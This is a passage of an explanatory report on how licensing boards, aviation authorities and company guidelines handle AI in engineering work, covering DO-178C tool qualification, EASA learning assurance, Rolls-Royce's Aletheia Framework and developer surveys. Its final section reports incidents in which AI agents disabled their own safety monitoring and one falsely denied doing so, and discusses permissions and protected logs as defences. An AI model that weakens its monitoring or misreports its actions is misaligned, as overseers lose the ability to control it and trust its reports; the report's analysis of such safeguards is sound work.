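Professional discipline doesn't apply to people who were never licensed. Evans reports that fraudulent use of seals is rising nationally, often by freelancers who find work online and use real engineers' licence numbers. Evans also notes that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. The North Carolina board has asked the state's attorney general for help. Evans says engineers may eventually have to use only authenticated electronic seals, which would be harder to fake than a picture of a stamp.

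### Sanctions, and the absence of AI cases

Recent RICS decisions show the range of penalties. RICS expelled a surveyor who submitted an assessment that was partly someone else's work (*Decision of the Disciplinary Panel*, 2026). It gave a reprimand with conditions and a fine to a candidate who copied part of a submission for his professional assessment (*Decision of the Disciplinary Panel*). RICS can also act against firms, and in May 2026 it suspended a member and his firm for 18 months (*Decision of the Disciplinary Panel considering the Interim Measures*, 2026). None of these cases is known to have involved AI, but a surveyor who passed off an AI's assessment as her own might face a similar charge of acting without integrity.

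As of early December 2026, neither RICS nor any engineering board appears to have publicly disciplined anyone over the use of AI. Recent penalties in the Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions*, for example, include fines of $300 to $1,500 for sealing projects with a lapsed licence or failing to meet continuing education requirements.

Courts and tribunals have already suspended lawyers in cases involving AI. In June 2026 a US appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief containing AI hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI, and the immigration courts followed in the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026). A Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*).

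The difference doesn't show that engineers use AI more carefully, because their mistakes are less likely to be found and made public. A judge can discover an invented court case by looking it up, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do the same. Few people recheck a beam calculation after an engineer has sealed it. North Carolina also keeps investigations confidential until the board issues a citation against the licensee. Even when a board punishes an engineer for lacking responsible charge, it may not mention that AI wrote the calculation.

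Investigators may also need training to recognise these cases. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, argues in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that boards should start preparing them now. She thinks investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool and whether it was used properly, under professional oversight, by someone who accepted full responsibility. She warns that guidance will be inconsistent for some time, and suggests that firms use AI for administrative work before using it for anything they seal.

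### Can one engineer answer for the tool?

The strictest rules place responsibility on the person who seals the work, but she may be unable to check the tool. Her employer may have chosen it, and the supplier may refuse to describe its training data. PEGNL concedes that full verification may not be practical for most tools based on language models. The engineer could lose her licence over an error that the supplier was better able to prevent.

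Often, however, an engineer can check an AI tool's output without understanding the tool. If AI sizes a beam, she can calculate the beam's strength by another method. British Columbia advises engineers not to rely on AI for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the reasoning behind its output. That seems too strict for cases like the beam. The case for the advice is much stronger if AI combines millions of measurements into a map of landslide risk that no engineer could recreate by hand. She could test the map against past landslides, but this wouldn't show how it performs on a slope unlike any in the records. PEGNL allows her to verify outputs by "traditional methods or professional judgment", but judgement alone is a weak safeguard against automation bias.

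A lack of time can be as much of a problem as a lack of knowledge. If an AI tool designs 40 steel connections a day and each takes half an hour to check, the engineer needs 20 hours to check each day's output. She can refuse to seal the designs, and the threat of losing her licence gives her a strong reason to refuse. But she may lose her job if she does, so a firm that sets impossible deadlines puts her in an unfair position.

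Removing her personal responsibility would make matters worse, because everyone on the team could then assume that somebody else had checked the connections. It makes more sense to give other people duties as well. The RICS standard makes firms responsible for choosing tools, questioning suppliers and managing risks, and British Columbia requires a second professional to review high-risk work. Engineers Europe's non-binding *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* also recommends independent review if AI influences design decisions or safety-critical parts, but only a basic check if it tidies up text.

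A board could make the employer's share more explicit with a rule like this:

Before a firm uses AI for work that needs a seal, the engineer in responsible charge records how she will check the results and how many hours she needs. The firm gives her those hours. If she cannot check a safety-critical result without relying on the tool, she does not seal it until a second engineer has tested the tool for that use and approved the result in writing. The project manager does not supervise the second engineer. The board may suspend the permit of a firm that overrules either engineer.

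This would make some AI-assisted projects slower and more expensive. It also wouldn't reach the supplier's developers, since many of them aren't licensed. NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of professional licensure. Until legislators require that, a firm can use its contract to make the supplier share the financial risk, but not to subject the developer to discipline by a licensing board.

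## Aviation: no certificate without evidence

Licensing boards mostly learn of bad work after somebody complains, but aviation authorities have to certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the EU. To sell the aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the design, including its software, meets the safety rules.

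An authority can also stop a certified aircraft from flying. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second fatal crash, and didn't clear it to return until November 2020. The episode also exposed a weakness in certification. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many findings on its behalf, and Boeing's staff had done so for much of the 737 MAX. Congress tightened the supervision of these employees in December 2020 but kept the arrangement.

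### How the evidence grows with the danger

Manufacturers usually justify their software by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. A manufacturer may propose another method, but it then has to persuade the authority that the method is as good. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft:

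| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
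| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No minimum |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No minimum |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. Most of the extra work comes from the independent checks, which someone other than the author must do, and from the tests. Suppose a flight computer limits the movement of the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. The limit applies if the aircraft is fast and either its flaps are up or a sensor has failed. At Level B, two tests of this decision are enough, one in which the limit applies and one in which it doesn't. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four:

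| Fast | Flaps up | Sensor failed | Limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The standard also requires requirements and code to be traceable in both directions. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), at Level A every system requirement must lead through two layers of software requirements to source code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it works. Evidence must also agree with the project's other records and pass review by someone who didn't produce it.

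### A language model that writes Level A code

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a team can rely on a software tool without checking its output separately. A tool needs qualification only if it removes, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard demands. The effort then depends on the software's level and on what the tool could do wrong. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

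| Criterion | What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error in a check that it automates, when the team also uses the result to justify cutting another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error, with no other step cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

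Suppose an avionics company has a language model write the code for the elevator limit. Engineers first write the detailed requirements. After the model drafts the code, an engineer who had no part in prompting it compares the code with those requirements. The team then derives tests from the requirements, runs them and measures which code they exercise. The company would do all this for code a person wrote, so the model needs no qualification.

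Language models often add things nobody asked for, and these checks are well suited to catching such additions. If the model adds a line that switches the limit off below 500 feet, the reviewer should notice that no requirement mentions 500 feet. If she misses it and every test simulates a higher altitude, the coverage report will show that the condition never came true. The checks would not catch an error in the requirements themselves, whether a model or a human wrote the code. The reviewer must also be independent, which the Pentagon's software instruction apparently doesn't require.

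The company saves only the time it takes to write the code, and at Level A verification usually takes more work than writing, so the team will be under pressure to skip some of it. If the team stops comparing the model's code with the requirements because the model has made few mistakes so far, the code goes into the aircraft without the verification DO-178C requires. Criterion 1 then applies, and the model must be qualified to TQL-1.

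TQL-1 requires roughly the same rigour for the tool as Level A does for the aircraft's software. Some conventional code generators have met this standard. They use fixed rules to translate diagrams drawn in a small, precisely defined language, so their makers can write a requirement and tests for each rule. A language model translates English, which is often ambiguous, and has no list of rules to test. Its developer didn't write requirements for the billions of numbers that determine its output, and probably won't open its training records to an avionics company.

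A good track record can't replace this evidence. As with the brake tool's test, 299 randomly chosen functions without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. A program with 5,000 functions could still have almost 50 faulty ones at that rate.

A qualified model might not stay qualified for long. According to Zietsman, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are unchanged. If only the environment changes, the team has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the impact and requalify whatever the change affects. A supplier that updates its model every month would restart this process each time, so the team would need a frozen copy of the model.

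Using the model as a reviewer looks much easier. If it checks human-written code for errors and the team cuts no other step, it needs only TQL-5, which doesn't require evidence about how the tool's developer built it. The team still has to state what the model will detect and show that it does. "Finds errors" is too vague to test, and a single miss would disprove a claim that the model reports every breach of 20 coding rules.

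A more promising approach is to have a language model write the code and conventional software prove it correct. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting AI-written code with minimal review "offers no path to certification" for safety-critical systems. In their pipeline, a language model writes Java code, software translates it into mathematical models, and three verification programs check those models against the requirements. Each failure goes back to the language model as an instruction for the next attempt.

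The researchers tried this on controllers for two mobile robots and an underwater vehicle, each about 220 to 620 lines long. All 15 runs ended in fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. Every run failed verification when the model received only compiler errors, so success depended on the verifiers' feedback. These programs are tiny compared with a flight-control system, and none of them controls an aircraft. An aircraft maker that used the proofs to replace reviews or tests would also have to qualify the checking software. The translation into mathematical models needs particular care, because a mistake there could produce a valid proof about a different program.

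### AI on board

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority people keep. It covered Levels 1 and 2 in the second issue of its concept paper on AI and added Level 3 in a draft third issue (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides | Software that sets out the crew's options after an engine failure |
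| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with a person | A system that flies an approach while the pilot supervises and can take over |
| 3 | Advanced automation, with the person remote or absent | A cargo drone that chooses its own diversion airport |

FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, resembles the first example. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes how it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decisions. Automation bias could lead a tired crew to accept a bad suggestion, so such a system isn't harmless just because its level is low.

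For systems that learn from data, EASA developed "learning assurance". The idea comes from a joint study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. A camera system that finds the runway and guides the aircraft towards it would go through these steps:

1. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may work. These might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and paved runways.
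2. It collects and labels images that represent those conditions, and keeps separate sets for training and testing.
3. It trains the neural network, records how it did so and shows that the network performs well enough on images it has never seen.
4. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because the conversion can change the results.
5. It verifies the complete system against its requirements, including what happens outside the permitted conditions.

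The process makes clear what to check, but not always how much is enough. For example, two engineers can disagree about whether 10,000 images represent every kind of haze. EASA therefore managed a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect and two partners looked for concrete ways to comply with learning assurance.

The concept papers are guidance. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to Ryan. Manufacturers still need certification in the meantime, so any that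 want to install a neural network have to agree with the authority on what evidence would be sufficient. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) names systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection.

The FAA plans to work within its existing certification system. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. This matters because a certificate covers a particular design, and an aircraft whose software keeps learning may no longer match it. The roadmap also recommends starting with less dangerous uses and warns against treating AI as if it were a person, since the people who design and operate it remain responsible. When an aircraft design has novel features that existing rules don't cover, the FAA can set special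 conditions for that design. This allows progress before a general standard exists, but each case takes effort and gives the next manufacturer limited certainty.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential for AI in flight control and collision avoidance but finds that it is still uncertain how to certify these uses with confidence. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

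Both authorities could eventually rely on a joint standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the engineering association SAE International calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025, the joint committee, formed in 2019, was aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) are due in mid-2027, so manufacturers may have the standard for six months before they see its worked examples. Publication won't make the standard binding, and the authorities will still have to accept it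 as a way of complying with their rules.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI apply to aircraft safety systems only through aviation law, so the Act doesn't create a second approval for aircraft. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and procedures. EASA presents its first AI proposal as a response to those requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation.

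These are the relevant dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission's duty to consider the Act's requirements when it writes aviation rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Direct duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as software that an airline uses to choose among job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Direct duties for high-risk AI in some products under Annex I, such as lifts |

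The first date follows from the amendment taking effect three days after its publication. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July. An aircraft maker shouldn't treat August 2028 as its deadline, because its duties will come from aviation rules whose dates the Commission and EASA have yet to settle. The amendment treats machinery similarly. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the maker of an AI-controlled hoist will find its requirements there instead of in the Act.

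The dates are later mainly because technical standards were delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a quality management standard for high-risk AI in October 2026 and were still developing the other high-risk standards.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is public or private, as Verfassungsblog notes. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases this partly on the EU treaties' treatment of national security and the role of international law in defence. The Royal Navy's ship-recognition tool would therefore fall outside the Act even if Britain were still in the EU. But if a company sells the same image software to an air force and a civilian airport, the exclusion doesn't cover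 the airport's use.

### Can these rules work for learned systems?

DO-178C assumes that people can specify what software should do and trace every part of it to that specification. The manufacturer can require a neural network to find the runway, but can't trace each of its millions of weights to a requirement. Zietsman quotes an EASA study's conclusion that the link between requirements and implementation becomes "statistical rather than deterministic". He also objects that a model can give different outputs for the same input. This is true of chatbots that choose words partly at random, but a runway detector frozen before certification should always give the same answer for the same image. But this doesn't help much if nobody can predict its answer for a slightly different image.

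According to Zietsman, ED-324 replaces parts of the old evidence. Manufacturers would have to show that their description of the operating conditions is complete, trace the data and the model instead of each line of code, and demonstrate statistical limits on performance. This is reasonable because the training data largely determines what a network does. But the description can still omit a condition nobody considered, such as a runway half covered by melting snow.

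Statistical evidence is also hard to get at Level A. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. Simulation can add hours, but they are useful as evidence only if the simulation reproduces the conditions that make the network fail.

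Manufacturers can reduce the evidence they need from the network by adding a conventional monitor. In the runway example, a simple program could compare the camera's guidance with the satellite position and a runway database, and disconnect the guidance if they disagree. If the network gives dangerous guidance once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million hours. Engineers can specify, trace and test the monitor under DO-178C, but they still have to show that the same cause won't make both systems fail. Low sun may blind the camera without affecting the satellite receiver. A wrong runway position in the database, however, could make the monitor reject good guidance or accept bad guidance.

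This works less well when AI does something that no simple program can check. A camera system for detecting other aircraft is most valuable when it detects a glider that isn't transmitting its position, but a monitor that relies on transmitted positions can't detect that the camera has missed one. A pilot who looks outside provides some protection, but a Level 3 aircraft may have no pilot on board. For such uses, the manufacturer would need to add a different independent sensor, such as radar, or restrict flights to airspace where every aircraft transmits its position.

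Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the written instructions that govern an AI system, such as the standing prompt of a software agent. These documents stay fixed until someone edits them, so an auditor can check them even if the model behaves unpredictably. Each would have to specify how people will verify its claims and which changes make it invalid. He offers his own checklist, PromptQ, and reports that 37% of the AI governance documents in a companion study fell below its quality threshold. A model may not follow even a complete document, so checking the document could supplement tests of the system but not replace them. Ordinary company rules would also benefit from stating which changes make them invalid. The lifting-equipment firm already reviews its rule when its AI tool changes, but under DO-330's logic it would also have to stop relying on the tool until someone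 had checked the new version.

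## Company guidelines: Rolls-Royce, and developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer

No outside body enforces a guideline that a company writes for itself, whereas an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. Rolls-Royce, which makes engines for aircraft, ships and trains, has such a guideline for its AI projects, and only the company can decide whether a project meets it. Researchers drew up another set of guidelines from what software developers at Microsoft told them, and tested it at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. Developers can ignore these guidelines without breaking any rule.

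### Rolls-Royce's 32 checks

Rolls-Royce calls its guideline the Aletheia Framework. Lee Glazier, who led the company's assurance work on data, built it, according to Rolls-Royce's release announcement, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2020). The company was developing AI to inspect critical components and worried about the jobs this might eliminate. In UNSW Business School's interview *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, Glazier describes working with data scientists, manufacturing engineers, ethics and personnel staff, unions and workers' councils. The team took its principles from documents such as the EU's ethics guidelines and its methods from the company's safety work on jet engines. Rolls-Royce published the framework for anyone to use in December 2020 and released version 2.0 a year later.

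Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* (2021) contains 32 checks in three groups:

| Group | Checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact | 1–9 | Look early, with employees or their representatives, for jobs that will change |
| Accuracy and trust | 10–21 | Analyse hazards to human safety, and state where the training data came from |
| Governance | 22–32 | Name a business owner, and get an export control manager to approve the data flows |

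Five of the accuracy checks continue while the AI is in use. The system has to:

- compare its results with the range of likely results
- keep processing test data for which the right answers are known
- have an independent, approved method, which can be a person, assess some of the same data
- confirm that the right number of assessments took place
- confirm that data arrived without errors.

Glazier explained to the trade publication TechInformed how the second of these works for software that monitors engines in flight. Every 12 minutes the system processes data from half a million past flights, and its answer has to match the known one to ten decimal places. He considers it almost impossible for a malfunctioning system to pass. This is good evidence that the software hasn't broken or changed. However, a model that has never recognised a certain kind of bearing wear will keep missing it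 and still pass the check, and only the independent assessment is likely to reveal the problem.

For each check, the project team supplies evidence, which can be anything from a written explanation to a link to the code. According to Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ*, the evidence has to satisfy "the individual reviewing and signing off an AI product". The company doesn't specify who this individual is or whether they must be independent of the project. The 2020 announcement gave executives and boards the job of providing evidence, and Glazier told UNSW that people know he will be looking at their projects. So some real review probably happens, but outsiders can't tell whether Glazier or anyone else can stop a project that fails.

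Teams first answer screening questions about possible ethical effects, and Glazier estimated that about 0.1% of all Rolls-Royce projects go on to the full framework. The share of AI projects must be higher, because most of the company's projects don't involve AI. The published booklet leaves out the screening questions, which determine whether a project has to complete the 32 checks. A team completing the framework can skip a check that doesn't apply, but is supposed to explain why.

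Inside Rolls-Royce, the framework is part of the Digital Product Integrity Passport, a set of assurance processes in the company's management system. It is therefore presumably binding on staff, though Rolls-Royce has published no penalty for ignoring it. The FAQ states that a superficial assessment will have little value and that the framework "assumes positive intent", but a rule needs a checker mainly for cases where that assumption is wrong.

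Version 2.0 is also looser than the first version in places. Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework* (2020) required a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists each way a process could fail and the consequences. Version 2.0 accepts any "formal risk analysis", which suits a small firm outside engineering but gives an auditor a less specific requirement to check against. The 2020 text also required a certified IT security expert to approve every system. In version 2.0, the cyber security check repeats the check on confidential information word for word, probably through a copying mistake, so a team could follow the current text exactly without anyone assessing whether an attacker could take over the system.

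### A completed worksheet

The most detailed public evidence that Rolls-Royce uses the framework is an example it published itself, Rolls-Royce's *The Intelligent Boroscope*. A borescope is a camera on a thin tube, which inspectors use to look for damage inside an engine that is still on the aircraft. The AI picks out features in the images, the inspector approves or corrects them, and she decides whether the engine is fit to fly. Some of the entries are much better than others:

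| What the team had to show | What it wrote, in brief |
|---|---|
| Results outside the likely range trigger a warning | The tool notifies the inspector if a result is outside its limits |
| A formal analysis covers hazards to human safety | The team has compiled a risk review with scores and actions |
| The algorithms have been assessed for bias | Development follows the Rolls-Royce software standards |
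| How much better the AI's insight is than a human's | The tools cut processing time by more than 75% |
| Who in the business is accountable for the outcomes | The inspector makes the final decision |

The fourth entry describes speed rather than insight. A tool that took a quarter of the time and missed twice as many cracks could have the same entry. To satisfy the check, the team needed an entry such as "on 400 blades with known damage, inspectors missed 12 with the tool and 20 without it" (the figures are invented). The last entry is also a poor fit, because an inspector is not the tool's business owner. She can answer for her decision about one engine, but she didn't choose the tool and can't withdraw it from the whole fleet.

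The published worksheet has no entry for check 8, on communicating with employees and others affected, and no signature or date. Some of the missing evidence may be in the internal documents it mentions, so the worksheet doesn't prove that the borescope is unsafe or that Rolls-Royce was careless. But Rolls-Royce chose the worksheet as an example for other companies to follow, and an independent reviewer with the power to refuse approval should have sent several of these entries back.

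Little else is known about how the framework is used. In *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December* (Gorski, 2021), the head of Rolls-Royce's data innovation team counted nearly 2,000 downloads, but a download doesn't show that anyone completed a check. Musiio, a music start-up, completed a worksheet and found that it couldn't afford some steps at its size. Rolls-Royce says outside experts who reviewed the framework had seen nothing as advanced, but no independent evaluation appears to exist. The company doesn't seem to have published how many projects have completed the framework or whether any has failed it.

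A regulator could still come to enforce the framework's five continuing checks. Rolls-Royce wants AI to help decide when to replace engine parts, based on the stress each part has experienced instead of the number of flights. Glazier told TechInformed that this use is safety-critical and needs a regulator's approval. He also told UNSW that he was working on five more frameworks, intended as a route to certification, and had discussed the subject with three regulators and the Ministry of Defence. If a regulator made the checks a condition of approval, Rolls-Royce could no longer decide alone that a weak entry was good enough.

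### Guidelines from developers, for developers

Rolls-Royce's guideline came from assurance staff, whereas *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) bases its guidelines on a survey of developers, the people who would have to follow them. In 2025 the researchers, from Oregon State University, Microsoft and the company DX, asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. They invited 8,000 people, 14.9% responded, and 860 responses were usable. The team drew 35 guidelines from these responses, 29 for particular kinds of work and six for all of it.

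The guidelines take these forms:

| Form | Number | Example | Wanted to adopt the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and demand | 21 | Use AI to make changes in pieces a person can review, and demand that it hold consequential ones for approval | 94% |
| Limit | 3 | Limit AI's access to personal and sensitive compliance data to the minimum it needs | 79% |
| Prohibit | 5 | Prohibit AI from certifying that its own output is correct | 83% |
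| Demand, in all work | 6 | Demand that AI ask for clarification instead of acting on missing context | 98% |

The percentages come from a second survey in August and September 2026. The researchers waited a year to see whether the advice would still hold after AI tools had changed. They collected usable answers from 217 developers at Microsoft and GitHub and 41 at Pfizer. Developers found a guideline clear in 92% of ratings, found it relevant to their work in 91%, and wanted to adopt it in 89%. These figures exclude the 6% of ratings marked "unsure".

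Developers were less keen on restrictions, and all eight scored below the average. Between 83% and 86% wanted to adopt each of the five prohibitions, and between 61% and 79% wanted to adopt each of the three limits. The least popular restriction, a limit on AI's role in mentoring, has little to do with safety. But one prohibition is against letting AI change live systems or access controls on its own, where a mistake could do a great deal of harm. One in seven developers who gave a definite answer didn't want to adopt it. A company can accept that if the guideline is only a suggestion, but live systems aren't protected if those developers let agents change them unsupervised.

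The high approval also calls for some caution. Only 8.3% of the 4,000 Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to answer. An engineering leader distributed the survey at Pfizer, so the response rate there is unknown. Four other companies declined to take part. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between Pfizer and the technology companies, but 41 people are too few to rule one out. If 33 of them favoured a guideline, the true share among similar developers could be from about 66% to 90%.

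The survey measured what developers wanted to do, and Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that people may have endorsed guidelines they wouldn't keep following in their daily work. Reviewing every AI-written change takes far longer than ticking "I want to adopt this", and some developers recognised the problem. One warned that creating hallucinated security reports is "vastly cheaper than verifying" them, and another thought that humans would not be able to keep up.

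The researchers deliberately let each developer interpret "responsibly" according to their own professional values. This probably made the advice easier for developers to accept, but it gave no say to the people who depend on the software, whom a team using IEEE 7000 would have had to consult. A patient and a programmer may disagree about which changes to a drug company's software are "consequential".

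That word also makes several guidelines impossible to enforce as written. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that each developer can decide which messages are consequential enough to need approval before AI sends them. Two developers could therefore treat the same message differently and both follow the guideline. The researchers intend the guidelines as a shared vocabulary for such disagreements. A team could use them to agree on a stricter rule, such as requiring approval before AI sends a customer a delivery date.

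Developers disagreed about a guideline that calls for AI to label its contributions. It was relevant to 95% of them, but only 81% wanted to adopt it. One supporter said reviewers check code more effectively when they know AI wrote it. One opponent feared that labels would give developers an excuse ("not my fault, AI wrote that!"). Both could be right, so a company could have its coding tool add the label automatically and still require the developer to approve the change under her own name. This would also fill the labelling gap in the Pentagon's software instruction.

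Companies that write software for machines are developing similar habits. Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery for *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*. Some teams share one set of instructions for their AI tools and keep it under version control, so that a reviewer can see which text applied when. One expert said a developer "cannot just take the code" but has to rewrite it. The interviewees lead AI work at their companies, and their accounts don't show how often developers use the code without rewriting it.

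### Do people follow guidelines that nobody enforces?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, changes what software developers decide (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a questionnaire about a fictional company they had just joined. About half the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

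Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 situations. In one, based on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to copy the data, compared with six of the 56 who didn't. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

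This result is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that codes are useless. The groups were so small that if the code had raised the share choosing an action from 50% to 65%, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. In one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who didn't, but even this gap wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for running 11 tests. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. It also measured intentions, since nobody copied any data.

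McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. In their own study, stories may have worked better than principles. One situation resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, and none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, so the students who follow such news may already have been more careful. But a company could easily describe a real accident next to each rule in its guideline.

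Surveys of office workers suggest that many ignore their employer's AI policy, though the numbers vary enormously:

| Report | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Office workers | 66% admit secretly using banned AI tools |
| September 2026 | UK workers | Almost one in ten have used a tool their employer bans or would disapprove of |
| October 2026 | Workers | Half use unapproved tools every month |

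The first figure comes from *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026), the second from the Deloitte survey in Claims Journal, and the third from *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026). Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap. A tool may be unapproved only because it hasn't been assessed yet, and using it is then less serious than using one the employer has banned. *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that many of 250 office professionals had put sensitive business information into public AI services. The software company PagerDuty published that survey, and companies that sell software to employers have some interest in making the problem look large.

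Nearly half of Canadian office workers have had no guidance from their employer on using AI safely, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026). An employer can't learn much from measuring how often staff follow rules it has never explained.

Even an accurate count of breaches wouldn't show that a policy had failed, because there might be more without it. A company could measure the effect of auditing by giving all its teams the same guideline and telling a random half that someone will audit ten of their AI-assisted changes each month. It could then compare how many unreviewed changes each half let through. Neither the surveys nor the ACM experiment separates the effect of a written guideline from the effect of checking that people follow it. The Californian trial of random safety inspections is still the better guide,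 and it suggests spending the money on checking.

An unenforced guideline can still help people who already want to do the right thing. A new developer may not know that AI-written tests can share the mistakes of AI-written code, and advice to have someone else check the output takes her little time to read. Such a guideline helps least when following it is slow and nobody would notice if she skipped it, which is true of much of the review that safety-critical work needs.

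### Written instructions to AI agents

Companies now write guidelines for AI agents as well as for staff. Choudhuri and colleagues propose turning their guidelines into "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. One file might tell an agent to split its work into small changes and stop before applying a consequential one. The agent gets the guideline every time, so a busy developer doesn't have to remember it, but the agent can still misread it.

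In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour and said it was making monitoring harder for models to disable.

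A clearer instruction might have prevented these two incidents, but the next agent could misinterpret a different sentence. Permissions limit what an agent can do even when it misreads its instructions. If monitoring has to stay on, the agent should work through an account that can't change the monitoring settings, so that any attempt to switch monitoring off fails. The false denial is a reason to log such attempts on a system the agent can't edit.

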